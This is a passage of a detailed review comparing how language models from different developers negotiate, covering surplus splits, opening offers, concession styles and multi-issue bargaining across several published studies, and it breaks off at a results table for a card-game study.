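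Averages over the six cross-play cells help to separate the role from the model:

| Model | Share as buyer | Share as seller | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 47.9% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 60.2% | 27.3% | 43.7% |

Buyers got 60.5% on average, so being the buyer was worth about ten points over an even split. The equilibrium gives buyers only 45.2%, and sellers did better in the tournament. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, because the buyer's prompt has a heading about a private advantage and the seller's has one about an information disadvantage. This might lead some models to ask for less when they sell, but none of the reported variations tests it.

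Across the buyer and seller roles, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 56% to 44% and Qwen3-Max by 59% to 41%, while GPT-5.2 beat Qwen3-Max by 54% to 46%. Liang and Xu express the same differences as swings of 11.3, 17.8 and 7.3 points in the buyer's share when two models switch roles. Each swing is twice the winner's margin above 50%, because the better bargainer raises the buyer's share when it buys and lowers it when it sells.

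Cross-play shows where an uneven self-play split comes from, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the tournament. The buyer's share averages 60.7% over all nine cells. It rises by about 10 points when Qwen3-Max is the buyer and by another 18 when Qwen3-Max is the seller. Adding both effects to the average gives an estimate of 89% for Qwen3-Max's self-play, close to the actual 91.4%, so its uneven split comes more from poor selling than from good buying. GPT-5.2 lowers the buyer's share by about 12 points when it buys and by 10 when it sells, which gives an estimate of 39% for its self-play, also close to the actual figure.

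Sums of this kind reproduce all nine cells to within three points, so a fixed strength for each model in each role accounts for these results, much as it did in the tournament. Liang and Xu, however, describe bargaining power as relational and not intrinsic to a model.

The cross-play averages also understate how well Qwen3-Max does as a buyer. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest average partly because it bought from Qwen3-Max, the weakest seller, while Qwen3-Max could buy from itself only in self-play, which the averages exclude. Qwen3-Max got a larger share from each of the three sellers than either of the other buyers did. But its deals with the other flagships took more than four rounds when it was buying, compared with fewer than two and a half when it was selling.

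These results give reason to doubt one of Liang and Xu's own conclusions, because it relies on self-play. In a variation with a retail price of $120, GPT-4o-mini earned $2,782 per negotiation as a buyer, while GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer does not necessarily earn more for its principal. But each buyer negotiated with a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini also faced a much weaker seller. The variation did not test whether GPT-4o-mini would earn as much when buying from GPT-5.2.

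### A stronger and a weaker model from the same developer

Liang and Xu tested only one pair of models that differed in capability, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 got 64.8% of the surplus as the seller and 52.3% as the buyer, an average of 58.6%.

GPT-5.2's advantage was clearest when it was the seller. GPT-5-mini got 41.9% when it bought from its own copy and 35.2% when it bought from GPT-5.2. With the same change of seller, GPT-5.2's share as the buyer fell from 52.3% to 37.9%. The evidence on buying is more mixed. GPT-5.2 got ten points more than GPT-5-mini when buying from GPT-5-mini, but only 2.7 points more when buying from GPT-5.2. The smaller gap could be chance, since a 2.8-point change in GPT-5.2's self-play share at the higher retail price was not statistically significant.

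The next table compares this pair with the three pairs of flagships. The last column shows the difference between the two models' totals, where each total is the model's average earnings from one deal as buyer plus its average earnings from one as seller.

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share over both roles | Winner's lead in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 58.6% | $513 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | 58.9% | $474 |
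| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 55.7% | $285 |
| GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | 53.7% | $203 |

The gap between OpenAI's flagship and mid-tier models was as large as the largest gap between two developers' flagships, and more than twice the smallest. Liang and Xu call the effects of developer and capability comparable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the developer is the better predictor.

They also found that giving GPT-5.2 more computation for reasoning shortened self-play negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but did not significantly change efficiency or the split. Both copies always had the same amount, so this experiment cannot show whether a model that reasons longer than its opponent gets a better deal.

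### Has the developer been separated from capability?

Cross-play between flagships cannot show that the developer outweighs capability, because all three models are in the top tier. A direct test would need to pair a stronger model from one developer with a weaker one from another, such as GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Flash, and Liang and Xu ran no such pairs. Each developer also has only one model in the cross-play, so the results cannot distinguish behavior specific to Qwen3-Max from behavior common to Alibaba's models.

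Qwen3-Max is the paper's main example of a developer's profile overriding capability, because it was the weakest seller even though the paper describes it as highly capable. Efficiency stayed above 98% when GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro sold to Qwen3-Max, but fell to 91.9% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and to 94.0% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-Max was also the seller in all three of the losing deals in cross-play. But the capability tiers rank models only within one developer, so Qwen3-Max may be less capable than the other two flagships.

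The same model was the best buyer of the three and realized slightly more of the surplus in self-play than GPT-5.2 did. A specific weakness at selling fits these results better than a general lack of ability. It is unknown whether Alibaba's other models would show the same weakness against other developers' models.

The order of the developers in self-play is less stable than Liang and Xu report. They write that it persists when the agents exchange only numbers, but in their figures for the individual models, the buyer's share then averages 52% with OpenAI's models and 46% with Google's, the reverse of the original order. Doubling the retail price to $120, which they tried only with OpenAI's models, raised the average buyer's share from 40% to 53%. In both cases most of the change came from GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-5.2 stayed between 38% and 41%. This suggests that any stable bargaining profile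 belongs more to a particular model than to all of its developer's models. The tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues supports that reading, because the gap in share of the available surplus between two models from the same developer was more than three times the gap between the two leading models.

One result from the price scenario of Zhu and colleagues, however, is the reverse of what capability alone would have predicted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 52.0% on their measure of surplus share, while Anthropic's newer and generally more capable Claude Opus 4.5 scored 44.7%. But with the additional software for tracking and planning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved slightly ahead, by 48.7% to 46.4%.

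### Developers differ more in cooperation than in bargaining

The developer seems to matter more in games where players can help or betray each other. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games from economics, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that game, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. The developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than a model's size, reasoning ability or generation did.

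Whether a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it demanded in the negotiation games, where demands ranged from 32% to 51% of what was at stake. A firm therefore cannot assume that a model that cooperates elsewhere will ask for less in a negotiation. The comparison is mostly between cheaper models, because Affonso tested the nine most capable models only against fixed strategies.

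Even the differences in cooperation changed from one generation to the next. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso also compared the wording of the models' reasoning and found that only Anthropic's models shared a clear style. When Anthropic's models were excluded, models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers. One company can therefore account for most of an apparent developer effect, as Alibaba does in the self-play results.

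*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Each model wrote a library of 75 strategies, which then competed in simulated evolution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 gave nearly identical results, though they are generations apart. But Google's Flash and Pro models differed from each other more than some models from different developers did, and Flash was more aggressive. The paper cautions against attributing differences simply to the developer, partly because each developer's own model also turned the strategies into code, so a difference between developers could reflect how well their models write code.

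### Why might developers' models bargain differently?

Liang and Xu do not claim to know the cause, but they list training data, the criteria for rewarding a model during training, safety training and the guidelines for human raters as possible sources. They reject the idea that training on human feedback gives all models a common tendency to favor buyers. Such a tendency would push every developer's models in the same direction, but OpenAI's leaned towards the seller and Alibaba's strongly towards the buyer. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to vary the later stages of training while keeping the underlying model the same, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's and Google's closed models.

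They therefore treat the profiles as descriptions of particular model versions. They expect developers to keep differing, but expect the specific shares and rankings to change as companies update their models. They advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before delegating a negotiation.

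## Do models from different developers open and concede in the same way?

Models differ in how they open and concede, but the differences are only loosely related to which developer made the model. One seller may open at three times its cost and come down in large steps, while another opens lower and hardly moves, and both can reach the same price.

### How researchers measure openings and concessions

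Bergemann and colleagues compute these measures from the recorded offers. Suppose again that the seller's minimum is $60 and the buyer's maximum is $100.

| Move | Price | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Seller lists the item | $120 | Opening: 120 / 60 = 2.0 times cost |
| Buyer bids | $72 | Opening: (120 − 72) / 120 = 0.40 of the asking price |
| Seller comes down | $90 | Concession: (120 − 90) / (120 − 60) = 0.50 |
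| Buyer comes up | $86 | Concession: (86 − 72) / (100 − 72) = 0.50 |
| Seller accepts | $86 | Seller's surplus share: 26 / 40 = 65% |

A seller's opening is the listing price divided by the seller's minimum, which stands for cost. A buyer's opening is the fraction by which the first bid falls below the asking price. Each side's remaining room is the distance between its last price and its own limit, and its concession rate is the fraction of that room it gives up per round.

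The buyer's measure depends partly on the seller. If the seller lists the item at $182, a buyer who can pay only $100 has to cut the price by at least 45%, even if it bargains mildly. The tournament still compares buyers fairly because they all bargained with the same sellers over the same items.

Tempo is the number of rounds before the negotiation ends, but researchers count rounds differently. Liang and Xu count each offer and its answer as one round, so the deal above takes four rounds. Zhang and colleagues count one turn by each side as a round, so the same deal takes three. Round counts are therefore comparable only within a study.

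### How the five tournament models opened and conceded

As a seller, OpenAI's o3 listed items at an average of 3.04 times its cost. The other four models listed them at 1.97 to 2.14 times cost, with DeepSeek lowest.

The past prices that agents could look up may explain where those four sellers started. For the Craigslist items, about three fifths of the catalog, the researchers set the lowest past price at half the highest. Given how they drew the sellers' minimums, a seller who asked the middle of that range would open at about 2.0 times cost on average, and one who asked the top would open at about 2.7 times. The four models therefore opened roughly at the middle of the range, while o3 opened above the top. The match is approximate because the Amazon items had other ranges.

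The five models' opening offers as buyers were much closer together, ranging from 34% below the asking price for DeepSeek to 40% below for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Concessions varied more than opening offers. As a seller, o3 gave up 55% of the remaining gap between its offer and its limit each round, more than any other seller, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up 43%. As a buyer, o3 gave up 47%, less than any other buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67%. A buyer with a limit of $100 who starts at $72 would offer $85 and then $92 at o3's rate, but $91 and then $97 at Flash's, leaving only $3 to gain.

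By the same arithmetic, o3 would list an item with a minimum of $60 at about $182, and at its average rate of concession the price would fall to $115, then $85, then $71. A seller who lists it at $125 and concedes at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate would ask $97, then $81, then $72. The high opening is worth $18 after one concession, about $4 after two and nothing after three. Real concessions vary in size, but the example suggests that o3's style gets a higher price only if the buyer agrees early. Its average share of 77% would mean a price of about $91 here, between its first and second concessions.

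Opening prices differed more between two OpenAI models than among models from three developers. As sellers, o3 and GPT-4.1 opened at prices at least 0.9 times cost apart, while GPT-4.1, the two Gemini models and DeepSeek all opened within 0.17 times cost of one another. Google's models differed more in how long they negotiated. Negotiations lasted an average of 5.72 rounds when Flash was the buyer and 7.07 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with o3 fell in between, at 6.50 rounds when it was the buyer and 6.86 when it was the seller.

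### How three newer flagships opened

The flagship models that Liang and Xu paired with one another also had distinct styles, judging by their written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro discussed the two sides' patience directly and claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. On a high-demand contract with a surplus of $2,161, that would leave the other side $173 to $389. Liang and Xu also describe these offers as 4% to 6% above cost, which would leave the seller only $96 to $144 on 80 units. The two descriptions don't quite match, but the first offer is extreme under both.

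GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and about covering costs. Qwen3-Max showed little reasoning and, as a seller, mostly answered with its cost plus a margin. This fits the finding that Gemini 3 Pro did best in cross-play and Qwen3-Max did worst as a seller. But the evidence is descriptive, and the reasoning a model writes down may not determine its offers.

Gemini 3 Pro won without staying close to the theoretical equilibrium. As a buyer, it averaged 21.5 points above the equilibrium share, compared with 15.0 points for Qwen3-Max and 9.5 for GPT-5.2.

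In self-play, the number of rounds varied about as much between models from the same developer as between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds and GPT-4o-mini 3.40. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.31, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B took 2.48 and Qwen3-Max 3.75. The flagship took more rounds than the other model at Google and Alibaba, but fewer at OpenAI.

Deals between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini took longer when GPT-5.2, the stronger model, was selling. On average, its sales took 2.46 rounds and earned it $931, compared with 2.03 rounds and $680 for GPT-5-mini's sales.

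### Does the first offer cause the result?

The aggressive openings of o3 and Gemini 3 Pro may not be why they did well. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek listed items at similar multiples of cost, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 72.6% of the surplus as a seller and DeepSeek only 49.6%. Most of that difference must come from what happened after the opening, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's slow concessions are the most likely explanation.

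A proper test would change only the first price. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* by telling some sellers to use an anchor and others not to. They found that anchoring influences language models as it does people. They also varied whether the buyer knew about the seller's strategy and whether the buyer reasoned before answering. But an instruction to anchor may also change a seller's later offers and arguments, so their result is better evidence about anchoring as a whole strategy than about the effect of the first price alone.

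The tournament results can't show whether opening helps, because the seller always opened. In Liang and Xu's self-play, where each side opened half of the negotiations, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. For the same four pairs of discount factors, Rubinstein's formula predicts that buyers would get about 8 percentage points more by opening.

First offers could still matter despite the 1.3-point effect, because the side that speaks second makes its own first offer one round later. When buyers opened in this experiment, their first proposed payment had a correlation of 0.86 with the final payment, but this does not prove that anchoring works. Demand alone could produce much of the correlation, because a buyer who expects to sell 80 units offers more at the start and pays more at the end than one who expects to sell 40.

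The two studies also differ in how much a buyer can learn from an opening price. In the tournament, the seller's minimum was secret, so the asking price was one of the buyer's few clues to it. Liang and Xu told both sides the production cost and the retail price. A buyer who knows that 80 units cost $2,400 to make can calculate the seller's gain from any payment, and so has less reason to read a high asking price as a sign of high cost. The sellers in the tournament could also point to past prices that favored them, while the buyers in the contract experiment had private information about demand.

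Liang and Xu report that in Hasija and Castillo (2025), buyer agents did better than supplier agents by anchoring. If so, anchoring can help either side, and the sellers' 63% in the tournament reflects the tournament's rules and prices at least as much as any general advantage of selling.

Twelve of the thirteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested kept a larger share of the surplus as sellers than as buyers. The median difference was 3.7 points, and the largest was 13.6, for Claude Opus 4.7. Speaking first cannot explain this, because the study balanced roles and had buyers and sellers open equally often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned that sellers ask for a lot, or that the permitted price range may leave sellers more room to do so, and their data fit both explanations. Taking a larger share also lost some deals. GLM-5.1 closed every possible deal as a buyer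 but only 90.2% as a seller.

In the same study, the thirteen models differed almost as much when their opponent made the first offer as when they made it themselves. The standard deviation of the surplus share was 12 points when the opponent opened and 13 points when the tested model did. This suggests that the opening is only one part of a wider bargaining style.

### Habits and reactions

A model's concessions depend partly on its opponent. In TERMS-Bench, every model bargained with the same programmed opponent, so differences in their concessions come from the models themselves.

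With each new offer, the program moves its price a fraction of the way towards its limit. That fraction is larger when the program's hidden urgency is high, and smaller when the tested model has just made a large concession. The program can walk away only after a grace period, and only if the model's current offer is beyond the program's limit, so an extreme opening carries little risk. Because these rules favor models that open high and hold out, the experiment is better evidence of a model's habits than of how well they would work against another language model.

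Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five styles, based on how their offers changed, their share of the surplus, and how often the opponent accepted the model's offer rather than the model accepting the opponent's. The table shows the three developers with more than one model in the test.

| Developer | Model | Style | Surplus share when a deal closed | Deals in which the opponent accepted the model's offer |
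|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anchor and hold | 69.9% | 77.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anchor and hold | 67.2% | 79.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anchor and hold | 64.1% | 75.8% |
| Google | Gemma 4 31B | Balanced | 64.1% | 74.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Balanced | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | Accepter | 53.5% | 67.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | Refuser | 36.3% | 34.3% |

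OpenAI's three models have three different styles. Anthropic's two models, which are consecutive versions, are the only ones from the same developer that share a style. The balanced style also includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so it covers five developers. The remaining style, anchor and concede, covers xAI's Grok 4.20 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Some of the differences between groups are small. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B are in different groups although their figures are almost the same.

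In one negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 had a minimum price of $49.60 and opened at $88. It first came down to $83, giving up 13% of the gap between its opening price and its minimum. By the fourth round it had reached $79, which the buyer accepted, leaving Claude with 89% of the surplus. In another, Gemma 4 31B had a minimum of $43.60 and opened at $75. It made a single concession to $68, giving up 22% of the gap, and the buyer accepted.

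GPT-4o-mini, selling with a minimum of $30.90, opened at $90. That is 2.9 times its cost, close to o3's average in the tournament. But GPT-4o-mini would not lower its price and left after one counteroffer, although the buyer could have paid $51.60. Whenever GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal, it was the side that walked out.

The example Zhang and colleagues give for GPT-5.4 does not illustrate its style as intended. They describe a weak result in which GPT-5.4, as a seller, came down from $55 and accepted $29.72, and they score its share of the surplus at about zero. But they give the seller's minimum as $17.80 and the buyer's maximum as about $29.70, and by those limits GPT-5.4 took almost the whole surplus. Its average share and how often it accepted the other side's price are better evidence for calling it an accepter.

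The models' bargaining speed matched their styles. When selling and speaking first, Doubao took 2.14 rounds and kept about 55% of the surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39 rounds and GLM-5.1 took 5.03, and both kept at least 75%.

### How stable are these styles?

Zhang and colleagues call the styles stable because no model changed category across six kinds of programmed opponent, ranging from candid to hostile. They also calculate that surplus share varied less than half as much across opponents as across models.

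That comparison depends heavily on GPT-4o-mini. Among the other twelve models, the standard deviation of the surplus share is about 6 points, while a typical model's share varies by about 5 points from one kind of opponent to another. The rate at which opponents accept a model's offer varies about as much between models as it does for one model across kinds of opponent. Most models do worst against the hostile program, so some of the variation across opponents affects all models alike, and their order can stay fairly steady even when their shares change. The evidence for lasting habits is good for models at the extremes, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, and weaker for those in the middle.

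### Does understanding the opponent change the offers?

A good negotiator would presumably adjust its offers after working out what the other side wants. Zhang and colleagues had thirteen models estimate their opponent's limit, urgency and attitude in every round. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but earned only a middling share of the surplus. The current models' estimates did not improve over the ten rounds. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would have inferred closed just 1% of the gap between its earnings and those of the best strategy the researchers could calculate.

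All thirteen models captured less of the surplus when the program's messages reflected its real attitude than when they were bland. The messages never changed the program's prices, so the loss came from how the models responded. The loss was statistically clear for nine models. It was smallest for GPT-5.4 (0.9 points) and largest for GPT-5.5 (7.2 points), two consecutive OpenAI models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that friendly messages lead models to concede too much, while pressure makes their bargaining brittle.

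Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested more directly how agents use knowledge of the other side's priorities. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each case. They used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, so the results are better evidence of how language models use information than of how models from different developers differ.

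Each side's score runs from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the best possible contract for that side. Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score from 0.650 to 0.719 and lowered the seller's from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss is less certain than the buyer's gain because it is smaller than two standard errors, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. Telling only the buyer what the seller wanted changed neither score by more than 0.016.

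By the middle of the negotiation, the agents had usually identified the other side's priorities correctly in their reasoning. Sellers then moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to move away from what they believed the seller wanted. When either side conceded, it seldom gained on its own priorities in the same offer. For instance, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

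Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making both agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals they reached were no more efficient.

In the 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was strongly related to the first price either side proposed, but only weakly to how much the buyer or the seller cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents anchored on the first number. But the researchers did not assign that number at random. Price also made up only 17% of what mattered to the buyer, and agents that bargain over price alone have more reason to resist an opening offer.

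## What happens when the models must divide several goods or settle several issues?

When two agents haggle over one price, every dollar one side gains, the other loses. When they negotiate over several goods or contract terms, they may value them differently, so a trade can make both better off. Each agent then has to find trades that increase the total value and also get a good share of that value, and a model may do only one of these well.

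### Books, hats and balls

In *NegotiateBench*, a benchmark, language models write programs that bargain. The benchmark uses a problem that Alex Feldgendler designed for a programming contest in 2018. Two partners divide a book, two hats and three balls, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each partner knows only what the items are worth to itself.

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball | Everything |
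|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner A | $4 | $0 | $2 | $10 |
| Partner B | $0 | $2 | $2 | $10 |

Suppose A gets a hat and two balls, and B gets the book, a hat and a ball. The split looks fair, since each partner gets three objects worth a total of $4 to it. But A does not want its hat and B does not want the book. If they swap these, A's share rises to $8 and B's to $6, so the total goes from $8 to $14.

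No division gives more than $14. A deal is Pareto optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Only four of the 24 possible divisions are Pareto optimal. All four give A the book and B both hats, and they differ only in how they split the balls.

Partners who openly compared their values would find the swap at once. But if B learns how much A wants the book, B can demand all three balls for it, leaving A with $4 and B with $10.

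### The first contests between different models

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) introduced the NegotiationArena platform in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* and used it to pair OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. They ran 60 negotiations for each ordered pair in each of three games.

In the resource game, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other starts with the reverse, and each tries to end up with as many total units as possible. The player who went second usually won. In decisive games between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76% when it went second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it did. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4 won 52%, so the two were about equal. GPT-3.5 was the weakest, winning only 23% to 40% even when it went second.

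In the ultimatum game, one player holds $100, the two negotiate how to split it, and both get nothing without a deal. The player with the money got the larger share in 77% to 100% of decisive games. In the price game, the seller's minimum was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60. Most pairs settled below 50 although the seller made the first offer. As the buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average, which gave it 95% of the surplus. In a fifth of its price games, GPT-3.5 helped the buyer by mistaking its production cost of 40 for the price it was supposed to get.

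In these games, trading one good for another can't leave both players better off. Every unit in the resource game counted the same, so one player's gain was the other's loss. GPT-4 sometimes offered ten X for three Y to diversify, which would make sense if scarce goods were worth more, but here it lost seven units by doing so. The win rates therefore show which model claimed more, but don't measure how well the models find joint gains.

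Bianchi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to fake desperation and beg, which raised its payoff by up to 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. Telling it to be cunning and insulting was riskier. In the ultimatum game, the insulting player won 82% of decisive games but averaged only about $49, no more than a polite player, because many negotiations failed.

In another 100 price negotiations between copies of GPT-4, the first and final prices had a rank correlation of 0.72. Bianchi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but the seller's cost varied from 20 to 40, and a higher cost could have raised both prices, much as demand could in Liang and Xu's contracts. Differences in cost are a weaker explanation for another result. When the buyer valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost, it answered the seller's first price with a higher one 41% of the time.

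### Two issues, then six parties

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) included games in which both sides could gain by cooperating. A landlord and a tenant might disagree about the rent but both want a long lease, so if they notice that they agree on the lease, they can settle it without either side giving anything up. In other games, the sides disagreed on two issues but cared about them unequally. If each side puts 70% of the weight on a different issue, splitting both issues down the middle gives each side a score of 0.5, while letting each side have its way on the issue it cares about more gives each 0.7.

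These cooperative games were the hardest. Among the models later paired with different models, copies of the same model scored only 0.52 to 0.56 when they reached a deal on two opposed issues with unequal weights, barely above an even split. GPT-4 did much better when both sides shared a single interest, scoring 0.99 in completed deals compared with 0.61 for Claude 2. But it reached a deal in 58% of those negotiations, compared with 75% for Claude 2.

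GPT-3.5 took 57% against GPT-4 in purely competitive games. This is the best-known example of a strong model losing to a weaker one, but the margin is little more than one standard error. In cooperative games, GPT-4 seems to have helped both sides. In completed deals, the two sides scored about 0.69 on average when one of them was GPT-4 and about 0.62 otherwise. Some of that difference may be a selection effect, because GPT-4 closed relatively few deals.

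Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, had six parties negotiate five issues in a building project, including its funding, location and environmental impact. Of 720 possible deals, 55 were acceptable to at least five parties, including the company behind the project and the ministry paying for it. Groups of six GPT-4 agents reached such a deal 81% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 groups.

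Groups that mixed the two models fell in between. Success dropped from 81% to 50% when GPT-3.5 played the company, which makes the final proposal, and to 62% when it played the parties that stood to benefit. GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own minimum, which ruined the outcome for everyone. Each experiment had only 20 runs, so the drop to 62% amounts to about four negotiations, and the evidence is stronger for the effect of GPT-3.5 playing the company. Adding parties also made agreement harder. Groups of three GPT-4 agents reached unanimous agreement 90% of the time, but groups of six did so only 33% of the time.

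### Do newer models find the joint gains?

In some settings, the best models come close to realizing all of the possible surplus. Zhu and colleagues had copies of each model negotiate a job offer with several terms, and compared them with 23 pairs of business students. The students realized 87.4% of the possible surplus. GPT-5 realized 96.0% and GPT-5.2 92.4%, but Claude Opus 4.5 realized 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. Adding software for tracking and planning raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 86.0%, while GPT-5 had little room to improve.

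Poor arithmetic is one possible reason for missed gains, since an agent has to add up the value of whole packages. GPT-5.2 made no calculation errors in the contests between different models, while GPT-4.1 was accurate only 5.4% of the time and realized 80.5% of the surplus when bargaining with a copy of itself. But Grok 3 did about as well as the students despite being accurate only 15.3% of the time, so arithmetic cannot fully explain the missed gains.

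*Mind or Message?* (2026) reports less favorable results. Its 160 pairs of agents agreed 96.2% of the time but lost 20.5% of the joint value on average. Only 0.7% of their deals were Pareto optimal, though a single badly chosen term can make a deal fail this test. Even on an issue where both sides wanted the same outcome, the agents chose it only about a quarter of the time, no more often than it appeared in the baseline packages.

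Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, used a game about shared resources to look for the cause. Each agent has private projects, such as one that needs three wood and two stone and earns 50 points. The agents exchange up to five messages each, then buy resources at the same time. If together they try to buy more of a resource than is available, both get nothing for that round. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve alone when given both agents' projects, so any shortfall had to come from the interaction.

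When the two sides' goals conflicted strongly, copies of the same model achieved 18.0% of the best joint reward without messages and 63.2% with them. But telling GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects in advance didn't help them find the best plan more often. They found it in 50.0% of rounds, compared with 52.9% without this information, although their average reward rose because they over-ordered less often. Knowing what the other side wanted was also not enough in the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues.

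Equal splitting explains only a little of the loss. Agents asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best result. Broken agreements seem to matter more. Agents had abandoned an agreed plan in 41.7% of the rounds in which they ordered too much, according to a judging model. They also repeated 29.2% of the plans that had worked but could have been better. They almost never took turns getting the larger reward, even when the best joint plan favored one side.

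### Do mixed pairs find fewer joint gains than matched pairs?

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, testing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in every pairing. The table shows the percentage of the best possible joint reward that each pair achieved.

| Pair | Strong conflict | Mild conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2% | 85.6% | 94.0% |
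| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 63.7% | 79.4% | 91.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 56.8% | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 89.7% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 74.1% | 85.1% |

In all nine comparisons, the pair of different models did better than the average of its two models' results in self-play. The advantage averaged about ten points when there was strong conflict and three points when there was no conflict. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help two agents coordinate when their goals conflict.

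Under strong conflict, the mixed pairs' advantage came from over-ordering less often, in 19% of rounds compared with 31% for matched pairs. They did not find better plans, reaching the best joint plan in 29% of rounds compared with 33% for matched pairs. In this game, the agents can break agreements they make in conversation. A binding contract would prevent most over-ordering, and might therefore remove the mixed pairs' advantage.

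Other studies don't show a general harm from mixing different models either. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the five models that played each other reached agreement 46% of the time on average, compared with 38% when they played copies of themselves. In Liang and Xu's study, where supply contracts were binding, Qwen3-Max lowered efficiency as a seller but not as a buyer. Mixing did the clearest harm in Abdelnabi and colleagues' study, where the two models came from the same developer but differed greatly in ability. A weak partner therefore seems a greater risk to the joint gain than a partner from another developer.

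### Bidding, bluffing and bargaining in one game

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested whether models can combine several of these skills over 50 to 60 turns. It adapts a 1985 card game in which four players collect sets of four matching animals. A set is worth from 10 points for chickens to 1,000 for horses. A player's final score is the total value of their complete sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three sets worth 1,250 together score 3,750, more than the 3,600 for the two most valuable sets. A horse is worth far more to a player with three horses than to a player with one, so players have room to trade.

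On each turn, a player either auctions a new card or challenges an opponent for an animal that both own. The auctioneer can sell the card to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the same amount. In a challenge, the challenger lays money cards face down, so the opponent sees how many there are but not their value. The opponent can either take the money and give up the animal or make a hidden counteroffer. If the opponent makes a counteroffer, the players exchange their offers, and whoever offered more wins the animal. Some cards are worth zero, so an offer of three cards may be worth 150 coins or nothing. The agents cannot send messages, so they can bluff only with the cards.

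The study covers 242 games. In 60 of them, all four players were language models. In another 168, one model faced three simple programs: TrackerAgent, which tracks every card and estimates its opponents' money; SetRaceAgent, which tries to collect complete sets; and EconomyAgent, which limits its spending. The other 14 games added Claude Sonnet 4.5. The skill rating in the table comes from 98 games and rises when a player finishes ahead of others.

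| Player | Developer | Skill rating | Games won against three programs |
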